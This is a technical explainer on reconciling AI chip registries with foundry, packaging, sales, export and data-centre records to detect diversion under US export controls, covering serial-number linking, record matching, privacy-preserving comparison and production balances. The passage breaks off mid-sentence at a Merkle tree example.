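# Reconciling AI chip registries with production, sales and export records

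## Which records exist and what it means to reconcile them

An AI chip registry lists individual AI chips, or the products that contain them, with an identifier, a holder and a status (in use, returned, scrapped) for each. AI chips, or accelerators, are the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of those on the market. Reconciliation means comparing two or more independent records of the same chips and explaining every difference, much as a bookkeeper checks a ledger against bank statements. A registry can be compared with records that factories, vendors, exporters, customs offices and data centres keep for their own purposes.

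Interest in a registry comes mostly from US export controls. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of chips that roughly matched or exceeded Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model, in computing performance and in the speed at which chips exchange data. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes how Nvidia created versions with slower links, the A800 and H800, for Chinese buyers. A second round of rules followed in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, administers the controls and classifies the restricted goods under two main codes, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers containing them. The rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers to a new user or use within a foreign country. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user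 that the rules do not allow.

Export rules change over time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US government was still allowing Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. Whether anyone broke the rules therefore depends on the date and the licence as well as the chip's location.

Diversion can also begin with a lawful sale. Grunewald and Aird described a hypothetical front company that runs a small cloud business in a country such as Indonesia or Thailand, where Nvidia could at the time ship without a licence. The company sends most of its chips on to China and keeps the rest running for real customers. Every document up to the delivery is genuine. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on someone being able to verify a chip's user after the sale and detect detours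 through third countries, but provide no way to do either. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Faisal reports, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### The chain of records

Every step in making and delivering an AI accelerator produces a record. The accelerator begins as one of several dozen rectangles on a silicon wafer at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Once cut from the wafer, each rectangle is called a die. A packaging firm joins the working dies to memory chips, and a manufacturer mounts the finished package on a board to make a module, the unit that the vendor sells. A server maker, such as Super Micro, builds modules into servers and often servers into racks, which then cross at least one border on the way to a data centre.

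| Step | Who writes the record | What it counts | Why it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer | Foundry | Wafers, grouped in lots | To run the production line and bill the chip designer |
| Die | Foundry or test firm | Working and failed dies on each wafer | To measure yield and keep dead dies out of packages |
| Package | Packaging and test firm | Finished and scrapped packages | To bill the designer and trace faults |
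| Module | Module manufacturer, for the vendor | Modules, each with a serial number | To honour warranties and handle returns |
| Server | Server maker | Servers and the modules inside each | To support and repair the product |
| Rack | Server maker or installer | Racks and the servers in each slot | To show the customer that the order is complete |
| Export | Exporter or its freight forwarder | Units, value, product code, named recipient | To meet a legal duty to declare the shipment |
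| Import | Importer or customs broker | Units or weight, value, tariff code | To settle duties; governments also draw trade statistics from it |
| Installation | Data-centre operator | Machines by serial number and position | To maintain, insure and depreciate them |

Invoices run alongside the whole chain, one for each change of owner.

The unit of counting changes from row to row, so records can disagree even when nobody has done anything wrong. Grunewald and Aird give the example of a Super Micro server that holds eight Nvidia H100 chips. A customs declaration for 100 of those servers lists a quantity of 100, while a chip registry has 800 entries for the same shipment. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the exact server model. Losses cause similar mismatches in the early rows, because some dies fail their tests and some packages are scrapped.

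Identifiers also differ between records. A die may carry an electronic chip ID, written permanently into the silicon during manufacture, but the serial number a customer sees belongs to the module or the server. Customs declarations generally give quantities and codes but no serial numbers, so an investigator can usually compare only totals at a border.

### Matching counts and matching identities

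Count matching compares only totals, such as chips imported against chips installed. Identity matching compares records serial number by serial number. Even with only ten chips, the totals can match when the serial numbers do not.

Suppose a registry lists chips 1 to 10 at one data centre. An inspector counts ten chips there, which matches the registry's total. The inspector then reads the serial numbers and finds chips 1 to 7, plus chips 21, 22 and 23. Chips 8, 9 and 10 are missing, and three chips that the registry does not list at that site are in their place.

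If M chips are listed but absent and U chips are present but unlisted, the two totals differ by M − U, which here is 3 − 3 = 0. Comparing totals measures only this net difference, so a shortfall of three could mean three missing chips, or fifty missing chips offset by forty-seven unlisted ones.

Those mismatched serial numbers are a discrepancy, meaning any difference between two records before someone has explained it. The vendor may have replaced chips 8, 9 and 10 under warranty after they failed, in which case its repair log should list the exchange. Or the operator may have sold them and borrowed three others from a sister site for the day of the visit. The registry would then place chips 21, 22 and 23 at the sister site, and a visit there on the same day would find them missing. If the repair log covers only the swap of 8 and 9 for 21 and 22, chips 10 and 23 are still unaccounted for.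 They are the unexplained difference, which is what remains after accounting for errors, timing, returns and scrap. An inspector also has to set a tolerance, the largest unexplained difference to accept without opening an investigation.

Identity matching has a weakness of its own, because a person can peel a label off one board and stick it on another.

### Why independent records are worth more than copies

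Suppose a reseller types a false customer name on an invoice. The freight forwarder copies the name into the export filing, the vendor loads the invoice into its sales database, and the registry takes its entries from that database. The four records now agree, but only because they all repeat the same false name. Unlike a fifth copy, a count at the data centre by someone who never saw the invoice would add evidence.

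Suppose, using invented numbers, that a record lists the wrong holder for one chip in 100. If two records have independent errors, both are wrong about the same chip in one case in 10,000, and comparing them misses the error only if both list the same wrong holder. If one record is a copy of the other, both are wrong for one chip in 100, and comparing them never reveals the error. Deliberate fraud falls somewhere between these cases, since a smuggler may control several of the people who fill in the forms. The best pairs of records therefore come from people with different employers and, if possible, opposed interests. A foundry that bills by the wafer and the chip designer that pays the bill are a fair example, because the designer loses money on an overcount and the foundry loses money on an undercount.

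Major vendors already track the sales and distribution of each product in product lifecycle management software. Grunewald and Aird expected exporters to fill the registry from this software, at a cost of about one full-time employee per company. That would be cheap, but it would make the registry a copy of the vendor's own records, so checking it against the same vendor's invoices would catch little more than typing errors.

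### What the registry proposals would have recorded

The main proposals date from 2023 and 2024. Grunewald and Aird, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed that BIS require reports from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers high-performance AI chips. Each report would list the chips' serial numbers (or a more secure device identifier), their models, the end user and the facility meant to house them. BIS staff would collate the reports in a database or even a spreadsheet. The US government had set a precedent in 1996 with a post-shipment reporting rule for high-performance computers, which had since fallen out of use.

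The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, published a companion plan the same month, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), with Grunewald as a co-author. It added a requirement that owners report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip. Without these reports, every destroyed chip would become a permanent discrepancy. For inspections, BIS would draw identifiers at random from the registry every two weeks and require the owners to submit those chips at short notice, perhaps by post.

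The number of inspections follows from a short calculation. If N chips out of a stock of S have gone astray, one random draw misses them all with probability 1 − N/S, and n draws miss them with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − p, where p is the desired confidence, gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of a million exported chips were smuggled, a random sample of about 229 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one smuggled chip. Repeating this every six months would take roughly 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme around $11 million a year.

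The calculation holds only for chips in the registry. BIS could not select an unregistered chip for inspection, however many inspections it carried out. Grunewald and Aird foresaw that exporters and resellers might fail to report sales or might report them falsely, and they proposed random inspections as the remedy. Inspections deter owners from losing track of registered chips, but finding unregistered ones requires comparing the registry with production or sales records. Both plans cover only exported chips, which complicates this comparison. Anyone checking the registry's total against a foundry's output would first have to subtract domestic sales and unsold stock from that output.

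*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider, international version. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, which auditors would use to detect diversion and assign liability for it. Each chip would receive a physical identifier during production, and foundries, assembly and test firms and end users could all track it. How to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip was an open question. The proposal also dealt with "ghost chips", which never enter the ledger. Sastry and colleagues thought that a secret foundry near the state of the art would be very hard to build, and that an existing foundry was unlikely to under-report. To check for under-reporting, they suggested installing instruments on the production line or examining a foundry's purchases of materials. They worried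 more about governments misusing the data, and raised the possibility of exempting small consumers.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, looked at the legal side in an evaluation it wrote before the 2024 US election. It expected a US policy to combine registration at manufacture with reports of later transfers. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD held over 95 percent of the market, so the government would have to deal with only two or three companies. Transfers between two foreign companies looked harder to cover. The United States would have to broaden its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, and allies would probably object. A president could order BIS to start a registry, but Congress would normally have to fund it.

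### What has become law

As of 4 December 2026, the US Congress had not enacted a chip registry. The closest proposal is the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. Under a July 2025 draft of the House of Representatives' bill, the Commerce Department could, but would not have to, keep a record of each controlled chip's location and current end user, and could make licence holders supply the information. Within a year of enactment, the department would have to require some means of verifying location before a controlled chip goes abroad. The options include periodic on-site audits or inventories, certifications by a US-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for, and signals exchanged with a trusted server. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had strayed or that someone had tampered with it. The draft does not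 direct the department to apply any of this to companies that fabricate chips without designing them, so a registry built on it might contain no data from foundries.

Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that a push was under way by July 2026 to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose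 approval the package needed. He also describes the current bill as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it is unclear how much of the 2025 draft survives.

No government registry of AI chips appears to be in operation, so for now vendors' databases fill that role. Nvidia is extending its own. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. For other customers, the vendor's information may become outdated soon after delivery. One person involved in a large order told Grunewald and Aird that, after the purchase, they contacted Nvidia only to get broken chips replaced.

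## Linking chip, module, server and rack serial numbers

Foundries, vendors and data centres identify hardware by different numbers, so anyone comparing their records must first work out which numbers refer to the same item.

### Identifiers at each layer

Several firms assign serial numbers to an accelerator on its way to the data centre. The table uses as an example the GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of accelerator that Nvidia sells.

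| Layer | Identifier | Who assigns it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die | Electronic chip ID | Foundry or test firm | Test pins, or software if the designer allows it |
| Package | Printed text or square barcode | Packaging firm | Camera or scanner, before a heat sink covers it |
| Module | Serial number | Vendor or its manufacturer | Label, barcode or software |
| GPU in a running machine | UUID and similar device numbers | Vendor | Software only |
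| Server or tray | Serial number | Server maker | Label or management controller |
| Rack | Serial number, plus the customer's own name for it | Rack assembler; customer | Label or inventory file |

The electronic chip ID comes first. IEEE-USA InSight, an engineers' magazine, described the version in a 2013 test standard: a register on the chip holds the manufacturing location, the wafer number and the die's position on that wafer, and tools costing under $250 can read it. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a similar 64-bit number, which the company writes during the first test of each device. Code that Ryhel (2022) adapted from Nvidia's gives the exact layout for some older Nvidia mobile chips:

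The 64 bits consist of 4 for the chip type, 4 for the vendor, 6 for the factory, 26 for the lot, 6 for the wafer, and 9 each for the X and Y positions.

The ID stored in a chip can trace it to one spot on one wafer. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, explains that the ID is written into one-time fuses before the die leaves the foundry, and that an inspector can read it through four or five pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC has such IDs for every AI chip. Nvidia does not appear to have published the ID's layout for its data-centre GPUs, and vendors often lock the test pins on finished products. Nvidia does let software read a chip ID on at least one current product, a vehicle computer. Its *System ECID Information* gives the length of that ID as 512 bits.

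The packaging firm can then print a square barcode on each package. The *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) from UTAC, a packaging company, recommends these codes for inventory control as well as for tracing faults.

The module's serial number is the one that appears in most sales and warranty records. *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (Nvidia, 2023) tells customers to read it from the label, with the software tool nvidia-smi, or through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote supervision. According to Nvidia's manual for the tool, the serial it reports matches the printed one, but several GPUs on one board may share it. The tool also prints a UUID, which is unique to each GPU and does not appear on any label, and a 64-bit device identifier that is also guaranteed to be unique. Running the tool once on every machine therefore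 produces a list pairing label serials with UUIDs. Gaming cards are harder to track this way. A contributor to the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through output that other users had posted and found no serial for any GeForce card.

Anyone can copy a serial number, and an owner can alter what software reports. A secret signing key inside the hardware gives stronger evidence of a device's identity, because the device can use it to answer a fresh challenge that an impostor cannot. Nvidia ships such a key in its switch trays, which connect the GPUs in a rack, and each manufacturing facility certifies the keys it installs.

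### The parent-and-child table

The standard way to link the layers is a table in which each row connects one item (the child) to the item that contains it (the parent). For example, Nvidia's DGX GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, or 72 GPUs, according to its *User Guide* (Nvidia, 2025). Each GPU of this generation joins two dies in one package. If each tray has two boards with two GPUs each, the table needs 18 rows for trays, 36 for boards, 72 for GPUs and 144 for dies, or 270 rows for one rack.

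The rows below follow one GPU upward from its dies. The serials and dates are invented.

| Child | Parent | Position | From | To | Who can supply the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies D33, D34 | GPU G17 | Left, right | 6 January | | Packaging firm |
| GPU G17 | Board B9 | 1 | 20 January | | Module manufacturer |
| Board B9 | Tray T5 | 1 | 10 February | | Server maker |
| Tray T5 | Rack R1 | Slot 11 | 24 February | | Rack assembler |
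| Rack R1 | Hall H2 | Bay A08 | 17 March | | Data-centre operator |

An investigator who reads D33 from a seized board can follow the parents up to R1 and then look up who bought that rack. The investigator can also start with a rack on an export filing and follow the children down to its 72 GPUs. An empty "To" column means the item is still in place. Checking that no child has two parents on the same day, and that no two children occupy the same position, catches many mistakes.

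Nvidia already produces much of the data needed to link serial numbers at the rack end of the hierarchy. According to Nvidia's *Automated Rack Import Process*, the factory generates an inventory file after a rack passes its final test, and the customer receives the file. A related Nvidia network guide shows staff looking up a rack's serial number in a factory database and exporting a list of the rack's contents. The list's columns include a component's serial number and, apparently, that of the item directly above it in the hierarchy. A separate site file pairs the customer's name for a rack, such as A08, with the factory's serial number.

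Running machines provide a second source for the same records. Software can read the serial number of each GPU's chassis, its slot and tray, and its position within the tray, as described in Nvidia's *nvmlPlatformInfo_v2_t*. Comparing these readings with the factory file would reveal a tray that had moved. Under Nvidia's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist*, installers confirm that each rack has 18 compute trays, nine switch trays and eight power shelves, but this count would not reveal a tray swapped in from another rack.

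The bottom rows are harder to get because they belong to other companies. SEMI's *Single Device Traceability Task Force*, an article from a chip-industry trade association, describes how a chip designer traces a failed package containing several dies. The designer sends the package's ID to the packaging firm, which replies with the IDs of the dies inside. The designer then takes those IDs to the foundries. Each exchange depends on a business relationship and a confidentiality agreement, so an outside auditor would need the vendor's help or a legal power to demand the data. In the forum thread *Jetson Orin Nano Assembly Test and Packaging Locations*, a user asked where the parts on a small Nvidia module had been packaged, and was told that no public list links module serials to packaging sites and that trade-compliance questions should go to a sales contact.

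### Matching two lists

Once the identifiers and the links between them are available, the comparison takes four steps. Suppose a registry and a vendor's sales list each contain 1,000 modules sold to several customers.

Investigators need to put serial numbers, chip IDs and positions into consistent formats before matching them. Some of the serials in Nvidia's 2023 guide begin with zeros, such as 0321719078904. A spreadsheet that treats this as a number drops the zero and breaks the match. Nvidia's software stores the 13-character chassis serial in a 16-character field and fills the rest with null characters, which a program must strip. Chip IDs can differ by tool. On Nvidia's developer forum, Alex15000 reported that two of the company's programs returned IDs with different values and lengths. Position numbers can differ too, so investigators need a conversion table. For one server, Lenovo's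 *Install the B200 GPU complex* lists GPU socket 2 as slot 24 in the management controller and module 2 in nvidia-smi. Investigators should keep the original entry next to the cleaned one, since careless cleaning can turn two different serials into the same one.

**Exact matching** pairs rows that have the same identifier of the same type. The type matters because one number can appear at two levels. In the sample output of Nvidia's guide, a baseboard and a GPU on it have the same serial number. For example, 720 modules might match as typed and another 240 after the missing zeros are restored, leaving 40 unmatched on each side.

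If records remain unmatched because a clerk mistyped a serial number or left it out, the model, shipping date and consignee (the named recipient) can still suggest which rows belong together.

**Sort the exceptions.** What still disagrees falls into four groups.

| Exception | What the comparison finds | A common innocent cause | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A serial on one list only | Delivery still in transit | Shipping records |
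| Duplicate | One serial on two rows at the same date | GPUs that share a board serial | UUIDs |
| Wrong parent | A serial on both lists, in different servers | A repair | Repair log |
| Wrong status | "Scrapped" on one list, "in use" on the other | A failed module that the vendor repaired and resold | Repair centre's receipt |

### Scoring partial matches

The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard theory for the third step in 1969. For each field, it uses the probability m that the field agrees when both rows describe the same module, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different modules. Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u). The method assumes that errors in one field are independent of errors in the others.

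Forty leftover rows on each side make 1,600 possible pairs. If every row has a partner, 40 of those pairs are true and 1,560 are false, so the odds that a randomly picked pair is true are 1 to 39. The values of m and u below are invented.

| Field | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| Shipping week | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.11 |
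| Consignee | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

For a pair that agrees on all three fields, the odds are

(1/39) × 1.98 × 9 × 19 ≈ 8.7,

which is a probability of about 90 percent. Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds, accepting pairs above the upper one, rejecting pairs below the lower one and sending the rest to a person. They proved that, for chosen rates of false matches and false rejections, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for the person to review. A pair at 90 percent would probably fall in the middle.

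A nearly correct serial is evidence of a match, but sequential numbering weakens it. Suppose the two serials differ in a single digit, which happens for 80 percent of true pairs and 0.1 percent of false ones. Such a near-match multiplies the odds by 800, to almost 7,000 to 1. But factories tend to number modules in sequence. In a batch numbered 00 to 99, every module has 18 neighbours whose numbers differ from its own in one digit. Within such a batch, the rate for false pairs (u) is 18/99, so the multiplier falls to 4.4 and the odds are only about 38 to 1. Exact matching comes first partly because it removes most of these neighbours from the pool.

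If the model and week agree but the consignee does not, the probability of a match in this example falls from 90 percent to about 2 percent, and the program rejects the pair. But a module that someone has resold without telling the registry would produce the same mismatch. An investigator looking for diversion should therefore probably leave the consignee out of the score and compare it only after linking the rows by other means.

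Modules from one delivery also share all three fields. The score can then show which delivery a row belongs to, but not which module.

### Repairs, returns and board swaps

Every hardware replacement changes the table, and the size of the change depends on the part. Under Dell's instructions, a technician can remove a single failed H100. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex* describes removing the entire baseboard, so all eight GPUs leave the server together even if only one has failed. For the DGX GB200, Nvidia requires a return number for any part sent back and allows only replacements that it has supplied.

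Suppose board B9 fails on 2 June and the operator installs B101 in its place. The registry still lists B9, with GPUs G17 and G18, in tray T5. The totals still match, but the serial numbers show one board missing and one unlisted. Five event records resolve this:

- the operator's note that B9 left tray T5 on 2 June;
- the vendor's return authorisation, which names both B9 and B101;
- the repair centre's receipt for B9;
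- the operator's note that B101 entered tray T5;
- the repair centre's final decision to scrap B9 or return it to stock.

The database manager then enters 2 June in the "To" column of the row linking B9 to T5 and opens a new row for B101. The rows linking G17 and G18 to B9 stay as they are because the GPUs are still on the failed board. If the manager deleted the old row instead, no one could later show where G17 was in May.

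The repair centre's receipt is the most valuable evidence because it comes from a different company. An operator who had sold B9 could report it as returned, and the first note in the list would look the same. The final decision also matters, because a repaired B9 may go to another customer as a replacement and would otherwise appear there without explanation. Records are harder to link when a workshop unsolders a GPU and mounts it on a new board, because the module serial number changes and only an identifier in the GPU itself still connects it to the old record.

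Ordinary management software can lose this history. Nvidia's import process names each tray's file after its rack and position, and importing a file with an existing name overwrites the settings without warning. A replacement tray in the same position would normally get the same name, so the old tray's entry would be lost unless someone had saved a copy. When the factory file is missing, Nvidia's *Manual Rack Import Process* has installers identify compute trays by their network cards' addresses, but a tray whose card had been replaced would then look like a new tray.

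### Record formats and minimum fields

EPCIS is the general-purpose format for recording items' histories. It comes from GS1, the organisation behind retail barcodes. EPCIS stores events rather than current states, and each event includes the items involved, the time, the place and the business reason. A 2022 revision added sensor readings. American drug companies use EPCIS to pass on data about individual packages of medicine.

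Three of its event types cover most of what a chip registry needs. A transformation event lists inputs and outputs, which suits packaging, where dies and memory go in and a finished GPU comes out. An aggregation event adds children to a parent or removes them, so swapping B9 for B101 takes one removal and one addition. An object event records something that happens to an item without changing its links, such as shipping or destruction. A company that finds a mistake can publish an error declaration that points to the corrected event and leaves the original event visible to auditors.

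The chip industry has its own standards for the lower layers. SEMI's T19 specifies how to mark a unique code on a bare die or package, T23 sets minimum requirements for a device ID that stays usable from manufacture to the final system, and E142 ties manufacturing data to a device's position on a wafer or other carrier. Adoption has been slow. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* reports that most companies have built custom systems that cannot share data along the whole chain, and that packaging firms with thin margins have been reluctant to implement E142, although this is beginning to change. The industry also resists new obligations. When the US standards institute NIST drafted a traceability framework, the Semiconductor Industry Association urged NIST to avoid even well-meaning efforts that could raise its members' compliance costs, noting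 that a single wafer can involve thousands of suppliers (SIA, 2025).

A registry could work without a common format if every report contained the same few fields:

- the identifier, its type and the company that issued it, since two makers may use the same number;
- the model or part number;
- the parent's identifier and the position within it;
- the event, its date and the date of the report;
- the place;
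- the previous and new holder;
- the resulting status;
- the number of a supporting document, such as an invoice, export filing or return authorisation;
- the company making the report.

An auditor can use the two dates to tell a late report from a late delivery, and the document number to find a record that someone else wrote.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

A server maker may not want a cloud company to see every serial it has sold, because the list would reveal its volumes and perhaps its other customers. SEMI's article argues for the same reason that an ID should disclose neither the lot number nor how many devices the maker has shipped. Nvidia's serials don't seem to meet that standard. Nvidia uses the placeholder 999WWYY123456 for a chassis serial in a switch manual, which looks like a three-digit prefix, a week, a year and a running number. The sample rack serial 1830625000808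 fits this pattern and would be item 808 from week 6 of 2025.

A tempting solution is for both companies to exchange hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a fixed-length string, and nobody can run it backwards. Equal serials give equal hashes, so the companies could compare the strings. The scheme fails because the inputs are easy to guess. Thirteen digits allow 10¹³ serials, and a fast graphics card can compute more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it can try every one in under 17 minutes. If the serials follow the week-and-year pattern, five years of production leave

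1,000 prefixes × 53 weeks × 5 years × 1,000,000 numbers = 265 billion candidates,

and the search takes less than half a minute. Electronic chip IDs would be no safer if they had the older 64-bit layout. With a known vendor and factory, 36⁵ lot codes, 25 wafers in a lot and 60 dies on a wafer make about 91 billion possibilities.

A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. The two companies agree on a key and send their hashes to a third party, which counts the matches. Without the key, the third party cannot test guesses. But either company could test guesses if it obtained the other's hashes, so the arrangement depends on the third party not passing them on.

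Private set intersection removes the need for a third party. In one common version, company A holds serials x and a secret number a, and company B holds serials y and a secret number b. A function H maps each serial to an element of a mathematical group where raising an element to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is practically impossible.

1. A sends H(x)ᵃ for each of its serials.
2. B raises these to the power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ in the same order. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for its own serials, in random order.
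3. A raises B's values to the power a, which gives H(y)ᵃᵇ.

If x and y are the same serial, the two final values are equal, because the order of the exponents doesn't matter. A now knows which of its serials B also holds. It cannot test guesses about the rest of B's list on its own computers, because it does not have b. If B shuffles its reply in step 2 as well, A learns only the number of matches. Published protocols can compare lists of about a million entries within seconds.

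The protocol finds only exact matches, so both companies have to clean their serials in the same way first, and a mistyped serial shows up as missing. Each company also learns the length of the other's list. More seriously, a company can add guessed serials to its own list and see which ones match. Limiting list length makes this harder, and the vendor could prevent it by signing every genuine serial and having the protocol accept only signed entries. A company can also leave out serials that it would rather not explain. Encryption cannot reveal an omission, but if the company had earlier published a cryptographic commitment to its full list, as Cankaya proposes for TSMC's production records, an auditor could detect any later removal.

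## Comparing the registry with foundry and packaging output

Factories record chips before they are sold, so an auditor can use factory records to calculate how many working chips exist and check whether the registry lists them all.

### The production balance

Every die that a foundry starts has to end up somewhere. For one batch of wafers,

dies started = (good packages × dies per package) + scrap + work in progress.

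Nvidia's H100 has one die per package, and its later Blackwell chips have two. An auditor who checks a calendar quarter instead of a batch must add the work in progress at the start of the quarter to the left-hand side, because an advanced wafer typically spends about three months in the factory. Most chips that ship in June began as wafers in the winter.

The number of dies on a wafer follows from geometry. The H100's die measures 814 mm², and a standard wafer is 300 mm across. A common approximation divides the wafer's area by the die's area and subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With d for the wafer's diameter and A for the die's area,

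dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63.

A thousand wafers therefore hold about 63,000 dies. The table follows one such batch, with invented figures for everything except the total.

| Where the dies are | Dies | Which record documents them |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the wafer test, or sat on a broken wafer | 18,900 | Foundry's wafer maps and scrap log |
| In stock before packaging, or on the packaging line | 5,100 | Stock and lot records of the foundry and packaging firm |
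| Lost in packaging, or failed the final test | 1,170 | Packaging firm's lot reports and scrap certificates |
| Good packages, top grade | 30,000 | Final-test log and delivery notes |
| Good packages, lower grade | 7,600 | Final-test log and delivery notes |
| Engineering samples | 230 | Chip designer's sample log |
| **Total** | **63,000** | Foundry's lot records and wafer invoices |

If every good package has left the factory and gone onto a module, the registry should list 37,600 chips from this batch, or 37,830 if its rules cover samples.

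The largest loss comes at the wafer test, where a machine touches each die with fine probes and records the results on a map of the wafer. Wafer yield is the share of dies that pass. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a die works with probability e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a die of 814 mm² has a yield of e^(−0.814), or 44 percent. An error of only 0.014 in the defect density shifts the yield by about five percentage points, so an outsider is unlikely to be able to calculate the yield of such a large die exactly.

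Designers recover some of the failures by selling imperfect dies. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but the main version uses 132 and a cheaper one 114, so a die with a few defective blocks can still be sold. Sorting dies into grades also affects which export rules apply. Nvidia's H800 for Chinese buyers used the same silicon as the H100, so an auditor cannot tell the two apart from a wafer count alone and needs the final-test log or the designer's product records.

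Engineering samples are early chips that designers give to partners for testing, often without an ordinary invoice. They are few but easy to overlook, and many work as well as the finished product.

### What counting misses

Suppose the auditor knows that the foundry processed 1,000 wafers but can estimate the yield only to within five percentage points. Five percent of 63,000 dies is 3,150. If the foundry made 44,100 working dies and reported 40,950, the auditor could not tell the missing 3,150, enough to fill 393 eight-chip servers, from an ordinary run of bad wafers.

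Higher production volumes do not reduce the percentage uncertainty. If dies failed independently of one another, chance alone would typically change the total for this batch by only about 115 dies. The rest of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the true yield, and it grows in proportion to production, reaching 50,000 dies when a million are produced.

A per-die record removes the need to estimate. It has one row for each position on each wafer, identified by the electronic chip ID, and each row gives the die's fate. An auditor can take the rows for good, delivered chips, cross off every ID that the registry contains, and get a list of the particular chips that are missing. The lot and delivery records then show which customer received each one. (If the registry holds only module serials, the auditor first needs the packaging and module makers' links between the two.)

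The obvious way for an employee to steal a good die is to mark it as failed and sell it, because the totals would still balance. A per-die record makes this riskier, since a working GPU with the ID of a die recorded as failed would show that someone had falsified the record or made a serious mistake. But somebody has to find that GPU and read its ID. Inspectors could look for the fraud earlier by picking failed dies at random from the wafer maps and asking to see them before the foundry destroys them.

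Foundries have a commercial reason to resist. Anyone who holds the complete per-die file can calculate the yield, which they guard closely from competitors.

### Packaging and memory as further counts

In the H100, the processor die sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin slab of silicon called an interposer, which carries signals between them. Interposers are also made on wafers. If 29 fit on a wafer, the 39,000 packages in the table (37,830 good and 1,170 lost) needed about 1,345 interposer wafers. Packaging capacity therefore limits the number of finished chips, however many dies are in stock.

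This second count isn't always independent of the first. TSMC packages many of the chips it makes, and someone who can alter its wafer records might also be able to alter its packaging records.

The memory comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory uses five stacks, so the 39,000 packages needed 195,000. Turning the 3,150 hidden dies into working H100s would require buying another 15,750 stacks. If the memory makers' deliveries, minus the stacks still in storage, exceed the declared need by that many, the auditor has reason to ask questions.

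The surplus may have an innocent explanation. The H200 uses six memory stacks, one more than the H100, so making 15,750 H200s in place of H100s would account for the entire surplus. The reliability of the memory count therefore depends on how well the auditor knows the product mix.

### Estimates from outside

Researchers without access to factory records run the same balance on assumed numbers. They multiply a foundry's monthly wafer capacity by the share that goes to AI chips, the dies per wafer and the yield, then check whether there is enough packaging and memory to finish that many chips. Others divide a chip designer's reported revenue by an average price.

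SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* applies the capacity method to the Ascend, the AI chip of the Chinese company Huawei. The research firm estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, would have advanced capacity for a conservative 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of this capacity for them. The calculation assumed lower yields than companies such as TSMC and Samsung achieve, and SemiAnalysis thought SMIC would very likely exceed the assumed yields.

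Estimates of chip output depend heavily on the assumed yield. If 80 large dies fit on a wafer, 45,000 wafers a month make 43 million dies a year before any losses. A yield of 30 percent leaves 13 million good dies, and a yield of 50 percent leaves 22 million. An estimate with a range of nearly nine million can help in judging China's overall supply of computing power, but it is too imprecise to show whether a shipment of a few thousand chips is missing.

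### A public fingerprint of TSMC's archive

An auditor who gets the factory's records has to trust that nobody has changed them. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its 2-nanometre process. Cankaya argues that an insider with database access could also help smugglers by deleting the records of chips they had diverted, and proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip ID archive now, before a dispute gives someone a motive to tamper with it.

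The fingerprint is the root of a Merkle tree. For four chips, TSMC would build it as follows, using a hash function H:

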